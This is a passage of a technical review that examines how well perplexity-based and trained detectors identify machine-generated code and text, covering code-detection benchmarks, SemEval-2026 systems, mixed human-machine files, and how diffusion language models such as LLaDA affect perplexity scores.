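| Up to 20 lines | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 21 to 50 lines | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| More than 50 lines | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The equipartition theorem would suggest an improvement with length, since averages over more tokens vary less. But the longest group contains no Python, the hardest language, so length and language are confounded here too. Puzzle difficulty hardly mattered, as average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.61 on easy puzzles and 0.64 on hard ones.

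In the longest group, the best detector was plain log-probability with Phi-1 as the scorer. DetectCodeGPT with the same scorer reached 0.84, so using altered versions made the result slightly worse. It also made detection much slower. On one A100 graphics processor, log-probability took an average of 0.27 seconds per program (45 minutes for 10,000 submissions), DetectCodeGPT 12 seconds (33 hours), DetectGPT 153 seconds (almost 18 days) and GPTSniffer 0.014 seconds (about two minutes).

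### The scorer matters more than the score

Phi-1 is the scorer in seven of the eight best results. Averaging the published AUROCs over the eight languages shows how far it is ahead:

| Scorer | Parameters | Log-probability, Rust only | Log-probability, all languages | DetectCodeGPT, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| WizardCoder | 3 billion | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
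| CodeGen2 | 3.7 billion | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| CodeLlama | 7 billion | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| StarCoder | 3 billion | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| InCoder | 1.3 billion | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

With Phi-1, plain log-probability does as well as DetectCodeGPT. Replacing StarCoder with Phi-1 raises the AUROC of log-probability by 0.21, while keeping StarCoder and replacing log-probability with DetectCodeGPT raises AUROC by only 0.07.

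On Rust, GPT-3.5's programs are usually more predictable than human ones to Phi-1, but usually less predictable to StarCoder. Expected log-perplexity is the writer's entropy plus the writer's divergence from the scorer. Apart from differences in how the scorers split code into tokens, the writers' entropies don't depend on the scorer, so the reversal must come from the divergences.

Phi-1 may lead because Microsoft trained it partly on programming textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had generated, which would lower the divergence between the two models. If so, the lead should shrink on code from another company's model, and it does. With log-probability, Phi-1 beats StarCoder by 0.19 on GPT-3.5's programs but by only 0.08 on Llama 3.1's, and that remaining lead must have another cause.

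Xu and colleagues recommend larger scorers because these should be closer to the commercial models that write most code, but their own results don't support this. CodeLlama, the largest scorer, is in the lower half of the table, and they found no significant correlation between a scorer's size and its results. With only six models, though, they could rule out only a very strong correlation.

The best scoring model also depends on the detection method. On C#, log-probability has an AUROC of 0.49 with InCoder and 0.90 with Phi-1, while LRR has 0.82 with InCoder and 0.37 with Phi-1.

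### Transfer to other generators

To see whether detectors still work when the generator changes, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 each solve 32 of the puzzles in all eight languages. They did not retrain the classifiers, which had learned from GPT-3.5's code. The AUROCs were:

| Generator | DetectCodeGPT with Phi-1 | GPTSniffer | C classifier | Python classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
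| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that perplexity generalises best, and its results are the most stable. But GPTSniffer does better on three of the four generators, with perplexity clearly ahead only on Gemini 1.0, and the C classifier stays above 0.9 on all four. The programs for each new generator come from just 32 puzzles, so the true differences could be somewhat larger or smaller.

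The stability depends on the scorer too. With StarCoder, the AUROC of log-probability rises from 0.56 on GPT-3.5's code to 0.66 on Llama 3.1's.

### Why the experiment can't test the proviso

Xu and colleagues attribute the transfer to both models being auto-regressive. The scorer predicts each token from the ones before it, and the generator chose each token the same way. They infer that perplexity will remain useful for new models, as long as those are auto-regressive too.

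All four generators in the experiment are auto-regressive, so the results can't show whether the order of writing affected them. The proviso about auto-regression comes from reasoning about the mechanism, and the experiment is compatible with it but doesn't test it.

The same experiment contradicts the proviso if it means that auto-regressive generation is enough for detection. GPT-3.5 wrote its Rust and Python one token at a time, but its Rust had higher perplexity under StarCoder than human code did, and no detector scored above 0.64 on its Python. The proviso could also mean that detection would fail for a generator that works in another order, which the experiment did not test.

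Differences in layout between human and machine-generated code could also explain the stable AUROCs. The human programs came from the same collection in every comparison, and all four models received the same instructions, which told them to output only code. If people who solve puzzles lay out their code irregularly, any model that has learned a tidy layout should be about equally easy to tell apart from them, whatever order it writes in. The detectors that add whitespace were the most stable, which fits this explanation.

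A direct test would be to give the same puzzles to a diffusion model trained on similar code. For prose, researchers have compared LLaMA with the diffusion model LLaDA on paper abstracts.

### AICD Bench and SemEval-2026

Larger benchmarks have since tested whether auto-regressive generation is enough for perplexity to detect machine-generated code. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) contains two million programs in nine languages, including code by 77 models from 11 families. The families are all auto-regressive and include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

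In the benchmark's main task, classifiers learn from puzzle solutions in Python, Java and C++. The test adds other languages, and it also includes research code and production software. Orel and colleagues report macro F1. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the programs with this label really belong to the class) and recall (how many programs of the class get the label). Macro F1 is the average for the human and machine classes:

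| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.457 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.450 |
| Every program labelled human | 0.438 |
| Best classifier using word counts | 0.431 |
| Six fine-tuned language models | 0.255 to 0.341 |

Fast-DetectGPT beats the trained classifiers only because they do worse than guessing. Labelling every program human-written scores 0.438, which implies that about 78% of the test programs are human-written. Labelling every program machine-written would then score 0.180, exactly what six of the simpler classifiers scored. The fine-tuned models probably also tended to label human-written programs as machine-written, though less consistently, since Orel and colleagues found human-written programs that every model misclassified but no machine-written ones.

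The kind of code affected detection more than the language did. The detectors' average macro F1 was 0.63 on puzzles in familiar languages, 0.42 on puzzles in new languages, and 0.20 on research and production code in familiar languages. Xu and colleagues tested only puzzles, so their comparison of languages leaves out the larger source of error.

Unlike macro F1, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. *From Tokens to Files* gives AUROCs for a sample of 20,000 programs from this task. DetectCodeGPT reached 0.70 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.64, so both rank programs better than chance. Ordinary classifiers trained on the benchmark's own examples stayed below 0.71. The likelihood ratio between two copies of one model, one trained on human-written code and the other on machine-generated code, reached 0.83. It was the strongest method on newly written files. At a false positive rate of 1%, DetectCodeGPT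 detected 6.5% of the machine-generated programs and Fast-DetectGPT 10.4%.

ACL's public competition, *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, used nearly the same design. The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, scored a macro F1 of 0.305. In *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, G, M and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in their own version, whose F1 score fell from 0.99 on training data to 0.35 on new languages and domains. It detected 88% of the machine-written programs, but 78% of the programs it flagged were human-written.

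Some trained systems did much better. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B, a general language model. It scored 0.480 with the usual threshold of 0.5, and 0.698 when they flagged only programs to which the model assigned a probability of 1.0 of being machine-written. Much of the failure on unfamiliar code therefore came from the threshold. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, reached 0.789 by training a language model to output a single token representing the class. They made only one cautious pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

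Chauhan and Nur (2026) report a score of 0.845 in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, but it may not be comparable with the other scores because they must have used a different test set from G and colleagues. Their precision and recall imply roughly equal numbers of human and machine programs, while the figures from G and colleagues imply at least three human programs for every machine one.

Fast-DetectGPT's 0.450 on *AICD Bench* is the closest available comparison for a zero-shot score. The best trained systems in the competition score far higher, although an untuned classifier can easily score lower.

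### Machine-written code inside human files

In practice, programmers often let a model finish or change part of a file. Suppose the machine-written lines have an average score of $s_M$, the human lines have an average of $s_H$, and the machine wrote a share $\rho$ of the file. If all lines have the same length, the file's score differs from that of a fully human file by

$$\rho s_M + (1-\rho) s_H - s_H = \rho\,(s_M - s_H)$$

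A file that is 20% machine-written therefore stands out only a fifth as much as one written entirely by a machine.

*From Tokens to Files* tested detectors on both complete and partial machine authorship. The same four models as before, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, wrote the training files. A separate test used four models that the trained detectors had never seen: Qwen3-Coder-Plus, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7. The AUROCs were:

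| How the machine code came about | Fast-DetectGPT | DetectCodeGPT | Six trained classifiers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New file from a specification | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.86 to 0.97 | 0.96 |
| The same, by unseen models | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Full rewrite of a human file | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.85 to 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Small changes throughout a file | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.69 to 0.85 | 0.81 |
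| End of a human file | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.52 to 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Gaps inside a human file | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 to 0.57 | 0.60 |

On complete files, the trained detectors do far better than the zero-shot ones, even on code from unseen models. They also transfer much better than GPTSniffer did from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 1.0, perhaps because their training files came from four different models. The zero-shot scores are below 0.5, so the machine-generated files look less predictable than human ones. Reversing the scores doesn't produce a usable detector either.

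Fast-DetectGPT does best on human-written files that a model has completed, where it beats all six trained classifiers. A likely reason is that the detector has most of the generator's prompt in these cases, because the human code at the start of the file is a large part of it. When a model writes a new file from a specification, the detector doesn't have the specification. The advantage is still of little practical use, because at a false positive rate of 1% Fast-DetectGPT detected only 3.3% of the completed files.

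A reviewer also can't use a whole-file score to find which lines to check. Xu and colleagues count line-level detection as a strength of perplexity, because a detector can average it over each line and highlight the most predictable ones. They did not test this idea, and it could wrongly flag closing brackets and standard imports, which are predictable no matter who typed them.

*From Tokens to Files* reports results on HybridCodeAuthorship, a collection of files by people and models with a label for each line. Log-rank separated machine lines from human ones with an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.50 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.47 for Binoculars. For whole files, log-rank had an AUROC of 0.007, which means that the purely human files almost always looked more machine-like than the mixed ones. The paper attributes this to the large amount of boilerplate in the human files.

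Trained methods can locate machine-written code when there is enough of it in one place. *From Tokens to Files* also describes a small neural network that uses the likelihood ratios and related measurements along a file to estimate the probability that each line is machine-written. The network separated machine-written lines from human ones with an AUROC of 0.93 when a model had written the end of a file in one piece. The AUROC was 0.70 when a model had filled a gap in the middle, and 0.60 when it had made small changes throughout the file, typically two lines long. On HybridCodeAuthorship, where machine-written passages are also typically two lines long, the AUROC was 0.59.

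Highlighted lines are much less reliable than a verdict on the whole file. On 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, the four versions of the detector falsely flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of the files. Using a separate threshold for single lines, the network falsely flagged 17% of human-written lines.

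## How diffusion language models write and how an auto-regressive model scores them

Every generator in the experiments so far writes from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start with text made entirely of masks or random tokens and turn it into prose or code over several passes.

### Filling in a masked text

A well-known open example is LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch with 8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens. Each round of training has three steps:

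1. The program draws a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, and replaces each token of a training text with a mask with probability $t$.
2. The model reads the damaged text, including whatever remains on both sides of each gap, and outputs a distribution for every masked position.
3. The program adjusts the model so that it gives the hidden tokens a higher probability.

BERT also learned from masked text, but at a fixed masking rate. LLaDA's training texts range from having a few gaps to being almost entirely masked, so it can also generate text from scratch. Nie and colleagues then trained it on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, masking only the responses.

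To generate a response, the user chooses a length and a number of steps. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It puts a row of masks after the prompt.
2. LLaDA predicts a token for every masked position at once.
3. The program keeps some of these tokens and masks the others again.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, with the kept tokens now visible to LLaDA, until no masks remain.

With 128 tokens and 64 steps, the program keeps two tokens per step on average. In principle it should choose them at random, because the training masks were random. Nie and colleagues found it effective to keep the tokens with the highest probability under LLaDA, a rule they call low-confidence remasking.

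LLaDA can also divide the response into blocks and generate them from left to right, finishing each block before starting the next. The tokens within a block can appear in any order. For example, a response of 128 tokens could be split into four blocks of 32. With blocks of one token, the model would be auto-regressive. A generator can therefore be partly auto-regressive, so a yes-or-no condition is too simple.

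### Diffusion models in use in late 2026

Diffusion language models are already in commercial use. Inception, which sells them, launched Mercury 2 in February 2026 and Mercury 2.5 in September. Inception's chief executive, Ermon, writes in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* that dozens of enterprises use Mercury in production, including for search, voice and coding. Mercury 2.5 generates 1,107 tokens per second.

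Google released DiffusionGemma, an experimental open model, in June 2026. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, say it builds on Google's research for Gemini Diffusion, and recommend the auto-regressive Gemma 4 where quality matters most. The model starts from random tokens and works on 256 positions at a time. Google calls this "block-autoregressive" in its documentation, which gives a limit of 48 steps per block. A block usually takes 12 to 16 steps, which works out to about 16 to 21 tokens per step.

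LLaDA has several successors. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters. In *LLaDA2.1*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), most of them at Ant Group, made generation faster with token editing, which lets the model revise tokens it has already kept (Yao, 2026, *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*). In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a new 8-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens.

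### Two tokens at once

Diffusion models are fast because they fill several positions in one step. The program draws each token from its own distribution, independently of the other tokens it draws in that step. Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, give an example with two masked positions that should contain either "New York" or "Los Angeles", both equally likely. The model correctly gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each in the first position, and does the same for "York" and "Angeles" in the second. If the program draws both tokens at once, half of the results are "New Angeles" or "Los York".

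Now let an auto-regressive model score the result. Suppose it gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each, the matching second word 0.999 and the wrong one 0.001:

| Pair | Drawn one after the other | Drawn at once | Scorer's total surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 50% | 25% | 0.69 |
| Los Angeles | 50% | 25% | 0.69 |
| New Angeles | never | 25% | 7.60 |
| Los York | never | 25% | 7.60 |

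The average surprise per token is 0.35 when the program draws the words one after another and 2.07 when it draws them all at once. The perplexity rises from 1.4 to 8.0, although the model's prediction for each position is correct.

The size of this effect depends on how much the tokens depend on each other. For a set of positions $S$ with tokens $Y_i$, Asadov and colleagues measure it by the total correlation, given the text already visible:

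$$C = \sum_{i \in S} H(Y_i) - H(Y_S)$$

In the city example, the separate entropies add up to two bits and the pair has an entropy of one bit, so $C$ is one bit. Let $p$ be the correct joint distribution of the tokens and $m$ the distribution that results from drawing them independently. The entropy of $m$ is $H(p) + C$. If the scorer's distribution is also $p$, its expected surprise at independently drawn tokens is

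$$H(m, p) = H(p) + C + \mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, p)$$

Since the divergence is never negative, filling the positions at once adds at least $C$ to the expected surprise.

Asadov and colleagues estimated $C$ for blocks of four neighbouring tokens in the base version of LLaDA. The average was 1.8 bits when the text on both sides was visible and 5.5 bits when the block and everything after it were still masked. If the scorer shared LLaDA's joint distribution, filling a block in one step in the second case would add at least 1.4 bits per token and so multiply the perplexity by at least 2.6. Decoders usually add less than this, because they can choose positions that depend less on each other.

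More steps also reduce the problem. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) proves that the smallest achievable error from independent draws never grows as the number of steps increases, and reaches zero at one token per step. Suppose an ideal model has to put ten items in random order. If it fills all ten positions at once, it uses every item exactly once only 0.04% of the time. This rises to 25% with two positions per step and 100% with one.

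Generating several tokens per step does little harm if the model is nearly certain of each one. $C$ can't be larger than the sum of the separate entropies minus the largest of them, so four positions with an entropy of 0.1 bits each lose at most 0.3 bits. *Stability-Weighted Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier theoretical result with the same conclusion. DiffusionGemma's recommended settings follow this principle. At each step, the program keeps the tokens with the lowest entropy, up to a limit on how much they could depend on each other, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. The settings also lower the temperature from 0.8 to 0.4 over the course of generation, which should make the text more predictable to a scorer.

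### One confident token at a time

According to *Divide and Conquer* (2026), recent diffusion models tend to fill one token per step to preserve quality. This prevents mixed pairs. If the program keeps the highest-confidence token at each step, the text's perplexity can also be well below that of ordinarily sampled text.

The two-token model from earlier shows how. Suppose a diffusion model gives *a* a probability of 0.9 and *b* 0.1 at each of 100 masked positions, whatever the other positions contain. At each step, the program draws a token for every masked position at temperature 1, keeps one of the most probable tokens drawn, and masks the other positions again. It can keep a *b* only if every draw was a *b*. With ten masked positions left, the chance of that is one in ten billion. With two left, it is 1%, and at the last position it is 10%.

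The finished text contains an average of 0.11 *b*'s, compared with ten under ordinary sampling. Its log-perplexity under a scorer with the same probabilities is 0.156 bits, compared with 0.469 for ordinary sampling and 0.152 for greedy decoding. The temperature was 1 throughout, so the rule for choosing positions had nearly the same effect as setting the temperature to zero.

In real text, each kept token changes the predictions for the others, so the effect won't be this extreme. The program also has to fill the difficult positions eventually, but by then it has more context for predicting them. If it chose positions at random, the confidence effect would disappear, and ordinary sampling one token at a time would give the usual 0.469 bits.

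Diffusion text can therefore be more or less predictable to an auto-regressive scorer than human text. Using few denoising steps and a high temperature should raise its perplexity, while using many steps, favoring high-confidence tokens and sampling at a low temperature should lower it.

### Low perplexity as a sign of success

Developers of diffusion language models usually can't compute the exact probability of a text under their own model, so they report generative perplexity, which is the perplexity of the model's output under a fixed auto-regressive scorer, typically GPT-2 Large. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) reports it as a measure of quality, on the grounds that lower values tend to go with more fluent text. A perplexity detector would treat the same low value as evidence that the text was machine-generated.

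Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, published in October, compared models trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They generated 5,000 texts per model, without prompts, and scored up to 1,024 tokens of each:

| Writer | Method | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 14.9 |
| Soft-Masked | masked diffusion, 1,024 steps | 16.7 |
| BD3-LM | diffusion in blocks of four tokens | 24.4 |
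| Auto-regressive baseline | left to right, temperature 1 | 34.9 |
| LangFlow | diffusion on continuous values, 1,024 steps | 36.9 |
| MDLM | masked diffusion, 1,000 steps | 59.4 |
| FMLM | diffusion on continuous values, 2 steps | 135.1 |

Some diffusion models produce text with lower perplexity than the auto-regressive model's, and others produce text with higher perplexity. A detector that looks for low perplexity would rate Soft-Masked's text as more machine-like than the auto-regressive model's. It would rate the human text as more machine-like than either, which fits the earlier finding that plain sampling often produces less predictable text than people do. The human texts also have lower perplexity because they come from OpenWebText, which imitates the collection of web pages GPT-2 was trained on.

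The perplexity of auto-regressive text varies just as widely. Kornhardt and colleagues report a generative perplexity of 7.5 when GPT-2 Large scores its own text, about half the value for human text. Holtzman and colleagues had measured 22.7 for plain sampling from the same model, so the lower figure probably comes from a more restrictive decoding setting.

These averages show that a diffusion model can write text that is highly predictable to an auto-regressive scorer. They don't give a detection rate for chatbots, because they come from models that write without a prompt.

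### More steps, and a rounding error

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) tested several models with different numbers of steps. On short news texts, FMLM's generative perplexity fell from 115.0 with one step to 96.5 with four and 72.1 with 32, compared with 56.9 for human text. On OpenWebText, the output of two other diffusion models, CoBit-M and ELF-B, became more predictable than human text as the number of steps grew.

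Better writing was not the reason in those two cases. CoBit-M's texts became more alike, and ELF-B repeated more tokens within each text. Both models' texts also became less like human writing by another measure, which compares whole collections of texts.

Some of the effect of extra steps comes from a rounding problem in the code that draws random tokens. Researchers at NVIDIA found that masked diffusion models with very many steps produced repetitive text, and traced the repetition to this problem. The code adds a random number to each token's log-probability and chooses the token with the highest total. A very unlikely token can be chosen only if its random number is very large, but rounding in 32-bit arithmetic limits how large that number can be. Likely tokens are therefore chosen too often, as they would be at a lower temperature.

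In one comparison, the generative perplexity was 31.24 with 32-bit arithmetic and 126.11 with 64-bit arithmetic. Adding the same ceiling to the 64-bit version reduced the perplexity to 28.64, which confirms that the ceiling caused the difference. A rounding error in the generator can therefore change a detector's perplexity score by a factor of four.

This might also explain why Kornhardt and colleagues report a generative perplexity of 59.4 for MDLM, while Franca and Tong report 110.5 with almost the same number of steps. The text in the *SOL* experiment also had a less varied vocabulary, as one would expect from the rounding error, but other differences in the setup could have the same effect.

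### A list of common words with a good score

To show how poorly generative perplexity measures quality, Franca and Tong built four text generators that have no trained parameters. The generators use only counts of words and phrases from a collection of texts, and never use the scorer. One of them, Periodic-400, lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until it has 1,024 tokens. Its output is always the same and begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and".

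GPT-2 Large gives this list a perplexity of 19.6. In the same experiment, human text scored 17.1, the auto-regressive baseline 35.3, and Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, 20.7.

The score is probably low because GPT-2 predicts the repeated tokens well. If the 624 repeated tokens were perfectly predictable, the first 400 would need an average surprise of 7.6 nats, about that of a one-in-2,000 event, to give a perplexity of 19.6. Another of the four generators, Mirror-5000, supports this explanation. It draws 512 random tokens from the 5,000 most common ones and then repeats them, and its perplexity is 40.8. If the repeated half were perfectly predictable, the random half would average 7.4 nats, nearly the same as the first pass through the list.

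Franca and Tong start from the sum of the generator's entropy and its divergence from the scorer. A generator can reduce this sum by writing more like the scorer, which lowers the divergence, or by writing with less variety, which lowers the entropy. It gets the best possible score by always outputting the scorer's single most probable text. A generator that reproduced the scorer's distribution exactly would score worse, because most of its texts would be less probable.

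To catch repetition, developers often also report the variety of tokens within each text. Periodic-400 passes this check because its single text contains 400 different tokens. Kornhardt and colleagues found the same weakness when they gradually replaced a collection of human texts with copies of one text. The generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, while the variety within texts hardly changed.

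Periodic-400 is a list of common words that would not fool a teacher, so it matters mainly as a counterexample, showing that a text can have low perplexity even if no language model wrote it. Plaid is more relevant to detection because it writes readable prose. In a small test with 35-word openings, people rated its text about as highly as human text, and its perplexity under GPT-2 Large was much lower than that of the auto-regressive baseline's text. A text can therefore have low perplexity without being particularly well written or coming from an auto-regressive model.

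### Scoring a text with the diffusion model itself

A detector could also try to score a text with the diffusion model suspected of writing it. However, the exact probability is impractical to compute, because it requires a sum over all the orders in which the model could have filled in the tokens, and the number of orders grows exponentially with the length of the text and the number of steps.

For LLaDA, Nie and colleagues use an upper limit on the total surprise instead. For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens, the program picks a number $l$ between 1 and $L$ at random, masks $l$ random tokens and adds up LLaDA's surprise at the hidden ones. It multiplies this sum by $L/l$ and averages the result over many random choices:

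$$-\log p(x) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})\right]$$

Here $M$ is the set of masked positions. Dividing by $L$ gives an upper limit on the log-perplexity.

In the city example, if the program masks one word of "New York", the other word makes it certain, so the surprise is zero. If it masks both, each word has a surprise of one bit, so the total is two bits. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is one bit, which is exactly the surprise of a pair with a probability of one half.

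The limit is higher than the text's actual surprise when the model's predictions depend on the order of filling. Suppose a two-token text has a probability of 0.5 if the model fills it from left to right and 0.125 from right to left. If both orders are equally likely, the overall probability is 0.3125, a surprise of 1.68 bits. The formula instead averages the surprises for the two orders, one bit and three bits, and gives two bits. According to Kornhardt and colleagues, the limit is tight for masked diffusion but looser for models that replace tokens with random ones. No such limit is available for many recent models that write with continuous values.

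The decoding setting causes a more serious problem for detection. The formula describes a model that fills one random position at a time at temperature 1. If the program fills both words of the city name at once, it writes "New York" only a quarter of the time. The true surprise is then two bits, but the formula still gives one, which is too low to be an upper limit. If the program prefers confident tokens, the formula overstates the surprise instead. In the two-token example, the text had an average surprise of 0.156 bits per token under the model's unmodified probabilities, far below the 0.469 expected from ordinary sampling. A test that attributes a text to the model only when these two values are close would reject the model's own writing.

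No published study appears to have tested this limit as a way to detect machine-generated text. Two papers on other problems come closest. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures how a model's error changes as the share of masked tokens rises from 5% to 50%, to try to infer whether a text was in the model's training data. *Every Step Counts* (2025) identifies which diffusion model produced a response, but it needs a record of the decoding steps, which a teacher with only the finished essay doesn't have.

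## LLaMA and LLaDA compared on 500 paper abstracts

The settings of a diffusion model can make its text more or less predictable than human writing. In *Can You Detect the Difference?*, Tarım and Onan test how this affects detection by giving the same two writing tasks to LLaDA, a diffusion model, and LLaMA, an auto-regressive model. They conclude that diffusion text tends to escape detectors designed for auto-regressive models, but their figures support this for one task and contradict it for the other.

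### Rephrasing and writing from a title

They took the titles and abstracts of 500 research papers from arXiv, an online archive. In the rephrasing task, each model received a whole abstract and had to rephrase it. In the title task, it received only the paper's title and had to write an abstract. LLaMA had 7 billion parameters and LLaDA had 8 billion. Both ran at temperature 0 and wrote at most 128 tokens, and GPT-2 scored the results:

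| Text | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 43.0 | 14.3 | |
| LLaMA, rephrasing | 18.4 | 5.0 | 0.95 |
| LLaDA, rephrasing | 44.6 | 14.7 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA, from the title | 25.3 | 7.8 | 0.86 |
| LLaDA, from the title | 17.3 | 11.3 | 0.92 |

Tarım and Onan don't give AUROCs. The last column is a rough estimate from the means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ of the human (H) and machine (M) texts, assuming that perplexities follow a bell curve:

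$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_H - \mu_M}{\sqrt{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_M^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Assuming a bell curve for the log-perplexities instead changes the estimates by at most 0.03.

A perplexity detector would detect most of the abstracts rephrased by LLaMA but do no better than chance on those rephrased by LLaDA. But when the models generated abstracts from a title, LLaDA's were the most predictable of all, so the same detector would probably detect them slightly more easily than LLaMA's.

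The claim that detectors miss diffusion text also lacks a direct test. Tarım and Onan mention preliminary experiments in which detectors missed more of it, but they give no figures. In the study itself, they used perplexity and other measurements instead of detectors.

LLaDA's low perplexity in the title task is consistent with its decoding settings. It generated 128 tokens in 128 steps, one per step, and kept its highest-confidence predictions. It generated the text from left to right in four blocks of 32 tokens, so the order could vary only within each block. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) lists block-wise generation as a feature of LLaDA and of open diffusion models from Google and NVIDIA, and notes that NVIDIA trained its models jointly on an auto-regressive and a diffusion objective.

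The experiment therefore compared a fully sequential model with a partly sequential one, at a single temperature. Dubois and colleagues had shown how much changing the temperature alone can change the perplexity of text from an auto-regressive model.

### How much of the original the models kept

Tarım and Onan also measured how closely the rephrased abstracts followed the wording of the originals, using BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of overlap that run from 0 to 1. LLaDA's rephrasings had a BLEU of 0.25 and a ROUGE of 0.61. LLaMA's had a BLEU of 0.04, barely above the score of about 0.03 that both models got when given only the title.

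LLaMA therefore kept almost none of the original phrasing, and Tarım and Onan note that its versions also drifted from the source's meaning. A model that drifts can produce more predictable content, so the large perplexity gap between 18.4 and 44.6 may reflect how much of the source each model kept more than the order in which it generated words.

Copying probably doesn't explain all of LLaDA's high perplexity, though. Suppose that 61% of the tokens in a rephrased abstract came from the human text, with the human text's average surprise, and the rest were as predictable as LLaDA's writing from a title. The log-perplexity would then be about

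$$0.61 \times \ln 43.0 + 0.39 \times \ln 17.3 = 3.41$$

which corresponds to a perplexity of 30, well below the actual 44.6. This is a crude calculation, because ROUGE is not exactly the share of copied tokens and new words also change the context for the copied ones. But it suggests that LLaDA's own words were more surprising when it rephrased than when it wrote freely.

LLaDA's rephrasings may be unpredictable because of the task, since an instruction to rephrase can push a model away from the most natural wording. The rephrasings also had a more varied vocabulary than the originals, with a ratio of distinct words to total words of 0.83 compared with 0.77. Auto-regressive models can produce unpredictable rewrites too, as Ebrahimi and colleagues found in their tests on rewritten news articles.

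### The burstiness claims

Besides perplexity, Tarım and Onan argue that LLaDA's text has human-like burstiness. In their background section, burstiness is the variance of perplexity from sentence to sentence, which is what the commercial detector GPTZero uses. In their list of measurements, it is the standard deviation of sentence length divided by the mean. The two can disagree, since sentences of equal length can differ greatly in predictability. The averages were:

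| Task | Human | LLaMA | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.251 |
| Writing from a title | 0.334 | 0.307 | 0.184 |

For abstracts written from a title, LLaMA's value of 0.307 is closer to the human value than LLaDA's 0.184, although Tarım and Onan state the reverse. A detector that treats uniform sentence lengths as a sign of machine writing would detect LLaDA's abstracts more easily than LLaMA's.

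The paper's table labels the differences between LLaDA's rephrased abstracts and the originals as not significant. This is plausible for perplexity, and the label probably applies only to that measure. The difference in burstiness is 0.083, which is about 12 times its standard error, given 500 texts in each group and standard deviations of about 0.11. The difference in vocabulary is even larger relative to its standard error.

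### The same pattern in an auto-regressive model

In their February 2026 workshop paper *A Metric-Driven Evaluation of Rephrased and Generated Texts*, Antipova and Horban used almost the same design but no diffusion model. They also took 500 abstracts, set the same two tasks at temperature 0, capped the output at 128 tokens and scored it with GPT-2. Their models were Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and IDEFICS-9B, which accepts images as well as text. IDEFICS needed an image to run, so they gave it a dummy one.

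The paper contrasts an "autoregressive" model with a "multimodal" one, but these labels describe different things. IDEFICS can read images, yet it also writes its text one token at a time. Its results are nearly identical to LLaDA's:

| Model | ROUGE, rephrasing | Perplexity, rephrasing | Perplexity expected from copying | Perplexity, from the title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.61 | 44.6 | 30 | 17.3 |
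| IDEFICS-9B | 0.82 | 44.6 | 40 | 17.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.39 | 46.5 | 32 | 24.7 |

The human abstracts in this experiment had a mean perplexity of 48.0. The fourth column applies the rough calculation for LLaDA to each model's figures.

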